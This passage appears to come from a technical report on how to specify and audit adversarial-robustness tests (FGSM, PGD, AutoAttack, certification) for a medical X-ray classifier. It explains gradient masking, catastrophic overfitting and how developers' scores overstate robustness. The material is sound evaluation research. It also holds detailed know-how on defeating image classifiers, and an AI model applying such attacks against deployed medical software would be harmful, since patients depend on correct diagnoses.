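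PGD's steps must also be long enough in total to reach the edge of the budget. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small network that classifies internet traffic, with budgets of up to 0.30 standard deviations of each input. The network's average accuracy across the budgets was 0.713 under FGSM but 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01, so the supposedly stronger attack did less harm. With steps of 0.05, PGD reduced the average to 0.679. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the weaker result to projection at small budgets, but they mistakenly treat ten steps of 0.01 as a distance of 0.30. The steps cover only 0.10, which is ample for the smallest budget but only a third of the largest. They recommend a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. An attack that starts from the original input with this step size can reach the edge only if it never changes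 direction, so it has no spare distance for correcting its course.

No single step size is best for every network. *ME-Net* (2019) found that smaller steps, down to 2/255 (about 0.008), made the attack stronger. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that a step size of 0.01 was more effective against its network than 0.007. Croce and Hein warn that testers may have to adapt PGD's step size to each new network.

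If a company retrains its classifier every year, a fixed step size that works well against this year's version may work badly against next year's, and the score would then rise with no gain in robustness. But if the company may choose new settings for each version, it has the freedom that pre-specification is supposed to remove. Researchers do vary the settings between networks. For example, *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) used 40 steps of 0.01 on one network and 20 steps of 0.003 on the others.

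The company can avoid the dilemma by fixing several step sizes in advance and counting an image as a failure if the attack succeeds at any of them. Adding another step size then cannot raise the score. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) pools runs similarly, using step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10. Its label "PGD-10×5" therefore means ten runs of ten steps, although most readers would take it to mean five runs.

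A specification can also include a check that the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that this does not raise the attack's success rate. Pintor and colleagues treat a run as not converged if its last ten steps produced at least 1% of its total improvement in loss. They cite two published evaluations, one with seven steps and one with ten, that overstated robustness because the attack had not converged.

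### Restarts, seeds and the rule for each case

Suppose two PGD runs each defeat 200 of the 1,000 X-rays, and 150 of those are the same. Each run alone gives a score of 80%, and so does their average. But robust accuracy requires counting an image as a failure if either run defeats it, so 250 images fail and the score is 75%. *ME-Net* counts restarts this way, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* also checks every step within each run. Carlini and colleagues extend the rule to different attacks, saying that a tester should take the worst result for each image before averaging over images.

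The number of restarts needed depends on the network. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points have worked well. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared full and reduced versions of several attacks, including PGD. Using one setting instead of eight reduced an attack's performance by about 4%. Also cutting the repetitions from five to one brought the total reduction to between 15% and 19%.

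The random seed fixes the starting points, so that another laboratory can repeat the same search. The seed usually has little effect on the score. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, scores varied by about 0.05% across repeated runs of an attack on the same model. But a company that missed its target by less than that could rerun the test with new seeds until it passed, unless it had specified the seeds beforehand.

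### The loss and the attacker's aim

For a classifier with only two answers, the choice between the logarithmic loss and the margin makes little difference, because the logarithmic loss rises whenever the margin falls and both therefore give the attack the same direction. The exception occurs when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein note that multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a constant changes none of its answers but does change the gradient of the logarithmic loss. If the constant is large enough, the gradient for a correctly classified image rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress, which is one form of gradient masking.

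With more classes, the choice of loss affects the result even without rounding. Mądry and colleagues' digit network scored 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD with the logarithmic loss, and 94.0% with a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest of the others.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack pushes towards one chosen wrong answer. The untargeted attack is easier in theory, but Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong class in turn can succeed more often in practice. A 40-step targeted attack lowered the digit network's score slightly further, to 92.7%. For a classifier that reports only "collapsed" or "not collapsed", the two attacks are the same. The company may still want separate scores for missed collapses and false alarms, because a missed collapse can do far more harm.

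### Preprocessing and randomness

The X-ray software may shrink an image, adjust its contrast and round its pixels to whole grey levels before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack makes no progress, even though a slightly larger change might fool the model. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to run a step like rounding without alteration when computing the model's answer, but to treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient.

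An attack that leaves out the preprocessing step is a weaker test, because it targets a different model from the one on sale. Pintor and colleagues list this among the common failures, citing a defence that compressed images but was tested with an attack that ignored the compression. The specification also has to define the budget as a limit on changes either to the hospital's original file or to the reduced image.

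Some models add random noise while they classify, which can make the score too high or too low. The noise makes each gradient unreliable, which weakens the attack, so Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over many random draws. But repeated attempts also give the model more chances to fail without any attack. If it misclassifies a certain unaltered image 5% of the time, the probability of at least one error in 20 independent attempts is 64%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using a fixed set of noise draws for each attack. The company should state the number of draws and whether an image must be classified correctly on all of them or only on a majority to pass.

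### Test cases, denominator and software

Two laboratories need the same images as well as the same attack. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* ran some of its attacks on 2,000 randomly sampled images, 200 from each class, and another random sample would give a slightly different score. A list of file identifiers settles the matter. (How many images the test needs is a statistical question, and depends on how precise the bound has to be.)

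The specification needs to state the denominator because even standard terms are defined in different ways. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines attack success rate over all test images and counts those the model already gets wrong as successes. In the earlier five-case example, that definition raises the attack success rate from 25% to 40%.

The choice of software can affect the result more than any of the settings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors. The starkest difference between libraries was for APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result of all the attacks at every budget. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or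 the choice of loss.

Even an attack library's documentation can be misleading. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) prints the FGSM formula without the sign function, which would describe a different attack, and makes clipping to valid pixel values optional. Scores can also vary with the version of the numerical library. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that the clean accuracy of ImageNet classifiers, and therefore their accuracy under attack, changed with the version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. If the company updates its software between annual tests, it should rerun the old classifier under the new version before comparing scores.

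### A published protocol

In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) describe a short protocol that can be checked against the table. They tested four small classifiers, including their own ZACH-ViT, on seven collections of biomedical images. They ran both FGSM and PGD with ℓ∞ budgets ε of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. PGD used ten steps of size ε/4, with projection and clipping after each step.

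Ten steps of ε/4 cover 2.5ε, which is more than the budget's full width of 2ε, so the attack can reach either edge from any starting point. The step size also grows in proportion to the budget. The protocol does not specify the loss, whether PGD starts at a random point, or how many restarts it uses. At the smallest budget, each step is a quarter of a grey level, which an ordinary image file cannot store, so the result could also depend on whether the tester rounds the altered image.

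Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero scored two-class tasks by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones. They scored the other tasks by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. Neither score measures accuracy under attack, the share of cases the model still classifies correctly. They then averaged each score over the four budgets, which can hide a collapse because scores of 80%, 40%, 8% and 0% have the same mean as 32% at every budget. A company could use the same attack settings, but it would have to report each budget separately and count the correctly classified cases.

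Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero suggest that other researchers could use their protocol as a template. They also caution that it is a stress test that provides no formal assurance, and that standard FGSM and a short PGD run do not comprehensively assess robustness to stronger or adaptive attacks. The protocol seems a reasonable standard for comparing small research models, but a regulator holding a company to an absolute figure would need the missing entries and a check that ten PGD steps are enough.

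### When the output is not a single label

In the tests described so far, an image passes if the model labels it correctly under every change the attack tries. Many medical products output something other than a label, so the company has to define which outputs are acceptable. It also has to change the attack's loss so that increasing the loss pushes the output towards an unacceptable one.

The X-ray product is such a case, because its autoencoder can reject an image before it reaches the classifier. Suppose that after an attack on 1,000 X-rays, the software classifies 600 correctly, rejects 250 and classifies 150 wrongly. The score is 60% if a rejection counts as a failure, 85% if it counts as a success, and 80% if the company leaves rejected images out. The 85% figure is defensible, since a person will look at the rejected images, but software that rejected everything would score 100% by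 that measure. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve showing how accuracy on unaltered images falls as the rejection rule tightens. They also want the attack to target the whole system, which here means fooling the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error below the threshold.

A program that reports several findings needs a rule for partial errors. If it reports 14 findings, each stays correct under attack on 95% of images, and the failures are independent, all 14 stay correct on only 49% of images. Without a rule, the company could honestly report either number. For a program that outlines a tumour, the rule might require a minimum overlap with a radiologist's outline. For one that measures the width of the heart, it might allow an error of up to 5%. The tolerance affects the score, as the budget does, so the company has to set both at the same time.

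Some products also display an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that influenced the answer. Rajhans and Khawarev found that attacks could change which inputs appeared important to a traffic classifier while its answers stayed almost entirely correct. A test that checks only the label would pass software that still reports a collapsed lung on an attacked X-ray but highlights the wrong side of the chest. If radiologists rely on the map, the company needs a separate limit on how much an attack may change it.

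## How much can an FGSM or PGD result overstate robustness?

A laboratory can follow a complete specification exactly and still report a score far above the model's robust accuracy. The gap is usually a few percentage points, but some models that scored above 60% in their developers' tests scored 0% when other researchers attacked them.

On a network without a special defect, stronger attacks lower the score gradually. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 86.36% of unaltered images correctly. It scores 60.44% under FGSM, 52.70% under PGD with 20 steps, 51.07% with 100 steps, and a little below 50% under AutoAttack. A regulator cannot rely on subtracting a fixed margin of this size from a PGD score, because gradient masking can make the gap larger.

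### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without making the model robust. Harmful changes still exist within the budget, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to three causes. A step such as rounding, or a numerical error, can leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness in the model can make the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. And if an image passes through a network many times before it is classified, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

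Masking can also arise by accident. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% whose raw scores were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. An improved form of PGD with the logarithmic loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, so the network looked almost perfectly robust. Other attacks with the same budget reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the raw scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

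### Training against the promised test

The most reliable way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each batch of training images and trains the network on the altered versions. Training against ten-step PGD takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. FGSM needs only one step, so it is a tempting substitute. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways with a budget of eight grey levels, then tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

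| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, with a step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The networks that scored zero had been fairly robust earlier in training. Their accuracy under PGD then fell to zero within a couple of passes through the training data, even as they got better at resisting FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Their explanation is that FGSM started from the original image moves each pixel by exactly ε up or down, or not at all, so the network learns to resist only changes of those sizes. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful changes tended to fall between those sizes.

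If the X-ray company promises "at least 70% under FGSM" and trains with FGSM to get there, it could pass with a classifier that PGD defeats on every image. This could happen without any cheating, because FGSM is the attack that takes the least compute to train with and the company's own test would show steady improvement.

A random start makes the collapse less likely, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the collapse returns at larger budgets. The paper argues that a random start helps mainly because it makes the changes shorter on average, and FGSM's straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances.

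A weak PGD test can miss the collapse too. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of a network every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD also rose, eventually reaching 86%. Those three steps, of two grey levels each, cover only six of the eight levels in the budget. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with five steps on a single batch, so two more steps may be enough to reveal it.

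Pan also investigated why training doesn't correct itself. Moving the network's parameters in a straight line from a robust average of recent values to the collapsed values changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the parameters back.

FGSM training can still be useful. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with FGSM and with PGD, then used a verification program to calculate their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. It was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. An attack that takes little compute can therefore be good enough for training, but the test has to be stronger than the attack used to train.

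### The re-evaluation studies

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers had argued that they withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for each of the seven, kept to the budget its developers had chosen, and defeated six completely and one partly.

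One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. Combined with adversarial training, it had scored 80% at a budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had therefore made the network less robust while raising its test score by 30 points. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws reduced its accuracy to 0%. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on masking, and its score remained 47%.

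These attacks took expertise because each had to be tailored to one defence. Even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had often evaluated their defences badly, so Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing settings. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts the defence as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds.

Two of the four are forms of PGD that set their own step size. Each starts with a step of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. One form uses the logarithmic loss. The other uses the "difference of logits ratio",

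DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z₁ − z₃)

where the z values are the model's raw scores for each class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of them. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores can't hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, is Croce and Hein's earlier method of looking for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries, so a masked gradient doesn't hinder it.

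Using different attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On one network, PGD with the logarithmic loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the ratio loss reduced it to 0%. On another, FAB found no errors, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 networks without random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported, and the exception scored 0.03 percentage points higher. The difference was under five points for more than half of the networks, but more than ten for 13 of them, including eight where it was more than 30. All nine randomised models in a separate test also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than ten points.

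The errors also varied enough between networks to reverse rankings. One network had a developer-reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the first scored 36.45% and the second 44.04%. A regulator who relied on the developers' figures would have rated the weaker network more than 20 points higher.

AutoAttack would need a change to work on the X-ray classifier. The ratio uses the third-highest score, and its targeted version also uses the fourth, but the classifier produces only two scores, one for "collapsed" and one for "not collapsed". The company would have to name a substitute loss before testing, such as the plain difference between the two scores.

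### Masking in newer methods

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that dates from 2019. It adds a penalty to the loss on each unaltered image, equal to a weight β times the difference between the model's outputs on that image and on an attacked version. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Two runs had identical settings except for the random seed:

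| | Clean | PGD, ten steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked run | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked run has higher clean and PGD accuracy than the regular run, but its AutoAttack score is about half as high. With these settings, which include a β of 3, seven of ten TRADES runs showed masking, which Li and colleagues defined as a PGD score at least eight points above the Square Attack score. All ten runs showed masking when β was 1, and none did when β was 6. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, appearing in one of six runs when β was 1 and in none when β was 3 or 6.

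If a company that retrains every year trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best PGD score, it will tend to keep a masked one. Li and colleagues repaired masked runs by adding noise to a few batches of training images whenever a measure of the attack's convergence showed a warning sign. This restored the average AutoAttack score to 19.99% but also lowered the PGD score, so a company judged on PGD alone would have no incentive to do it.

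Diffusion-based purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise in many small steps before the image is classified. The aim is to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that earlier tests had overstated the robustness of this defence in two ways. Some tests had computed the gradient incorrectly. In one case, a numerical library rounded the step times, so the gradient calculation could use slightly different steps from the purifier. Most tests had also purified each attacked image only once, although the outcome is partly random and an attacker may be able to send the same image again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation understates this risk.

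With correct gradients and repeated purification, robustness fell below 17.19%. Part of that drop comes from stricter counting, which treats an image as lost if the defense fails on any attempt. But Kassis and colleagues also report that AutoAttack with correct gradients did significantly better than earlier attacks when each image was purified only once. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness to norm-bounded perturbations.

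Kassis and colleagues brought accuracy to about 0% even against the vote by using a different kind of attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. As *TARO* (2026) points out, this attack is limited by perceptual similarity and not by a standard norm, so the result does not refute a claim about an ℓ∞ budget. *TARO* confirms that two standard purifiers score 0.0% under the attack but reports that two newer methods, one of them its own, score much higher. Given how earlier defences fared, those higher scores need independent testing.

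AutoAttack can also be unreliable against purifiers. It includes a version for randomised models, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases in which that version was less effective against purifiers than the standard one. A company that sells software with a random component therefore can't assume that the version for randomised models is the harder test.

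Simpler cleaning steps have the same weakness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested JPEG compression as protection for AI agents that read web-shop pages. Accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attack took it into account. The test was small, but the uncertainty ranges for the two figures do not overlap.

### The leading models, and other kinds of attack

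Masking is less likely to inflate scores on the RobustBench leaderboard, because they come from AutoAttack. The best CIFAR-10 score at eight grey levels rose from 59.53% in Croce and Hein's 2020 study to 75.28% in Bunzel's survey of July 2026. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a leading network reached 87.28%, with 95.51% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the top scores at four grey levels are a little above 60%, and one of these networks scores 62.12% with 78.80% clean accuracy. A company that promised 90% robust accuracy at these budgets would be promising more than the best research models achieve on ordinary photographs.

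Each of these scores also covers only one kind of change. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may do badly when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, or rotates the image. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey with its own testing software, reports a gap of 23.5 points between the average and the worst case when leading models face several kinds of attack. It also describes a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues in which 16 models faced nine attacks at 20 strengths, and worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

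That last result is less dramatic than it sounds, because an attacker picks changes that cause errors and can easily push a model's accuracy below that of a coin toss. The strongest settings in such a benchmark may also exceed any perturbation budget a manufacturer would promise to withstand. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy is more useful. If a classifier scores 70% against one kind of attack, 60% against another and 20% against a third, its average is 50%, but an attacker who can choose among them will reduce accuracy to 20% or less. A commitment that covers several kinds of change should therefore count an image as a failure if any of them causes an error.

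### Warning signs

Some patterns of results can't occur if the attack is working properly. Most of the following come from a list by Athalye and colleagues:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises as the budget grows | The attack missed changes at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one |
| The score keeps falling as the tester adds steps | The original attack stopped too early |
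| One-step FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD got stuck, or its steps were too short |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | The gradient is misleading |
| Random changes cause errors where PGD finds none | PGD is searching in the wrong places |
| Accuracy stays above 0% with an unlimited budget | The attack fails even when every image is open to it |

Li and colleagues' masked run shows the fourth pattern, since Square Attack reduced accuracy to 12.15% and PGD only to 28.72%. Thermometer encoding also shows it. The defended model's accuracy fell to 67% on images designed to fool a different network, but only to 80% under its developers' own attack, which had full access to the model.

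A warning sign proves that the test is unreliable, but it does not show whether the cause is the model or the attack settings. A test with no warning signs may also be unreliable. Researchers have come to treat the list of signs as a sufficient check, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it misses some cases of masking, particularly in models that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might not cover every case.

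*Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) provides an example of one of these signs in a detector that tells photographs from AI-generated images. The detector's accuracy under PGD was 35.5% at ε = 0.01 and 40.6% at ε = 0.05, so the attack succeeded less often with the larger budget.

Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so it is at most 35.5% at ε = 0.05 on the same test images. The 40.6% figure is therefore at least 5.1 points too high, which a reader can work out without access to the detector. The true value could be far lower, because the attack missed at least 51 images that it had beaten at a smaller budget, and it may have missed many others.

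The cause could be masking or the step size. If the steps grew with the budget, they would be five times as long at ε = 0.05 and might jump over narrow regions of error. Rerunning PGD with more, smaller steps would test the step-size explanation. If that made no difference but Square Attack lowered the score, masking would be the more likely cause. In the meantime, a tester can correct the table by counting an image defeated at one budget as defeated at every larger one.

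The detector also gives no answer when its uncertainty is high, and Yumlembam and colleagues report that their combined measure rejected about 61% of successful attacks. That share applies only to the altered images that FGSM and PGD found. A better attack would find others, and the detector might accept more of them.

### The case for fixed, simple attacks

Despite this record, a fixed attack such as FGSM or a short PGD run has real advantages in a regulatory commitment. It takes little compute, and another laboratory can reproduce the result with the same seeds and software. The company can also run it on every version of its classifier and compare the results. An attack that an expert designs for one particular model has none of these advantages, and its result depends on the expert's skill, so a company could get a better score by hiring a less skilled expert.

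The argument about computation is the weakest of these. The gradient-based parts of AutoAttack take up to 1,900 steps per image, about the same as the 2,200 gradient calculations in the illustrative PGD specification. For 1,000 X-rays, that is roughly equivalent to 24 passes through a training set of 78,468 images, so the test should take no more computation than a typical training run. Athalye and colleagues add that limiting the attacker's computation is not meaningful, because a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

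Repeatability is a stronger argument, but it supports any attack with fixed settings, including a strong one such as AutoAttack. Those fixed settings are why the scores of 59.53% and 75.28% can be compared.

An attack's scores can be compared across versions only if the attack overstates every version's robustness by a similar amount. If the regular TRADES run were this year's classifier and the masked run next year's, the annual report would show an improvement of more than four points under PGD, even though the AutoAttack score had fallen by almost ten.

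Developers can also train against a published test. Athalye and colleagues compare a final attack, designed after the developer has finished the defence, to a final measurement on held-out test data. By that comparison, a company that trains against the exact attack it has promised to withstand is being tested on its training set. How much this overstates robustness depends on the attack. Networks trained against FGSM can fall to zero accuracy under PGD, whereas the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points under AutoAttack. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, also concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of performance against real-world attacks.

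A simple fixed attack is best used to reject models, because a model that fails it needs no slower test. Testers should run AutoAttack, adapted where necessary, on any model that passes, followed by an attack by someone who knows how the product works but did not build it. The company can report the score from the fixed attack so that regulators can compare versions, and separately report the share of images the model classified correctly under every attack. Only the second figure should count towards a claim of robustness, and the company should lower it whenever someone finds a better attack.

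## Can a mathematical guarantee replace an attack test?

Robust accuracy cannot fall below certified accuracy, whatever attack someone invents later, because each certificate is a proof. Vidot and colleagues list such proofs among the evidence that could help certify aircraft software.

Two methods produce most certificates. Verification calculates what a network can output over all permitted inputs, and randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Certificates can replace an attack test for small networks and small budgets, but at the usual budget of 8/255 they cover far fewer images than the network still classifies correctly under attack.

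### Following every permitted input through a layer

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. Its one hidden layer computes a sum and a difference and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The margin is a − 2b − 0.2, which is positive when the answer is right. For the unaltered input, it is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5.

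The simplest kind of verification, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity forward:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| b | 0 | 0.3 |
| Margin | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The lowest margin comes out negative, so the method cannot certify this input. But this bound is too pessimistic, because a is lowest only when x₁ is 0.4 and b is highest only when x₁ is 0.6, and no single input has both values.

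A better verifier keeps the formulas and splits the problem into two cases at the ReLU. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the margin is 3x₂ − x₁ − 0.2, which is at least 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, b is zero and the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the input is robust.

Each ReLU whose input has an undecided sign can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about 10¹⁵. Verifiers therefore start by approximating each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The developer can also train the network to keep the bounds tight, which makes proofs easier.

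### How much verification can certify

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six networks trained for certification. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

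| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
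| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For the standard network at 8/255, verification places robust accuracy between 35.49% and 36.83%, a precision that no attack test can offer. But at 2/255, verification does not show which CIFAR-10 network is more robust, because the wide network's range contains the standard network's entire range. The undecided images alone took about 35 days of machine time across the six networks.

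Attacked accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is much higher. The leading model in Bunzel's survey scored 75.28%, and a network that Pan trained with a fast single-step method averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. Some of that difference arises because the upper bounds from attacks are too high, but the certified network also misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Few hospitals would accept that error rate in exchange for a proof. Progress has also been slow. The average certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* in 2024 was a quarter of a point below the standard network's 35.49%.

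Certified results seem to reproduce well. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained networks in one shared software library, using the best published settings of several methods, and found negligible differences from the original results.

Size is another obstacle for the X-ray company, because its X-rays have about 16 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for a network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. However, some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change, so the result does not show that certified accuracy at 4/255 is achievable for a network of that size.

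### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works without analysing the network. The software makes many copies of an image, adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change the share of copies that receive each answer.

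Let p be a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that receive the top answer. No change with an ℓ2 size below

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell-curve variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to the direction of the attack, and 1.28σ from the image, so 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary reduces the correct share to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below the given number of standard deviations. The share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50%, a tied vote, at 0.64. Any other classifier with the same 90% vote keeps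 at least as large a correct share at each distance.

A radius of 0.64 is larger than RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, but an ℓ∞ attacker changes every value at once. Changing each of d values by ε produces a total change of ℓ2 size ε√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and √150,528 is about 388, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ budget is 0.64/388, or about 0.42/255. This is roughly a nineteenth of the usual 8/255. For the company's greyscale X-rays, the guaranteed budget is about 0.73/255.

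More copies would not close the gap. If 2,000 copies all agreed, p at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.9965 and the radius would be 1.35, which is still less than one grey level on the colour image. To cover four grey levels on an X-ray with a 90% vote, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 2.7 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no classifier could find a collapsed lung under that much noise.

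Certification also takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ran a smoothed ImageNet classifier 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. Certified accuracy was 56.08% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel when spread evenly over the image.

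The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so the company would have to sell that version rather than the underlying network. It could save time by certifying only its test images and using a smaller vote in hospitals. But an attack near the edge of the radius can bring the true vote close to 50%, and a vote of 50 copies might then easily pick the wrong winner. The software would need to withhold an answer when the vote is close.

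### When the proof is wrong

A verifier is software and can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looks for them using 26 small networks trained to misclassify particular altered inputs while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. A planted error was kept only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts found it, which left 206. Each of these cases passes a very strong attack test but is known not to be robust, so a verifier that reports a proof of robustness for any of them must be wrong.

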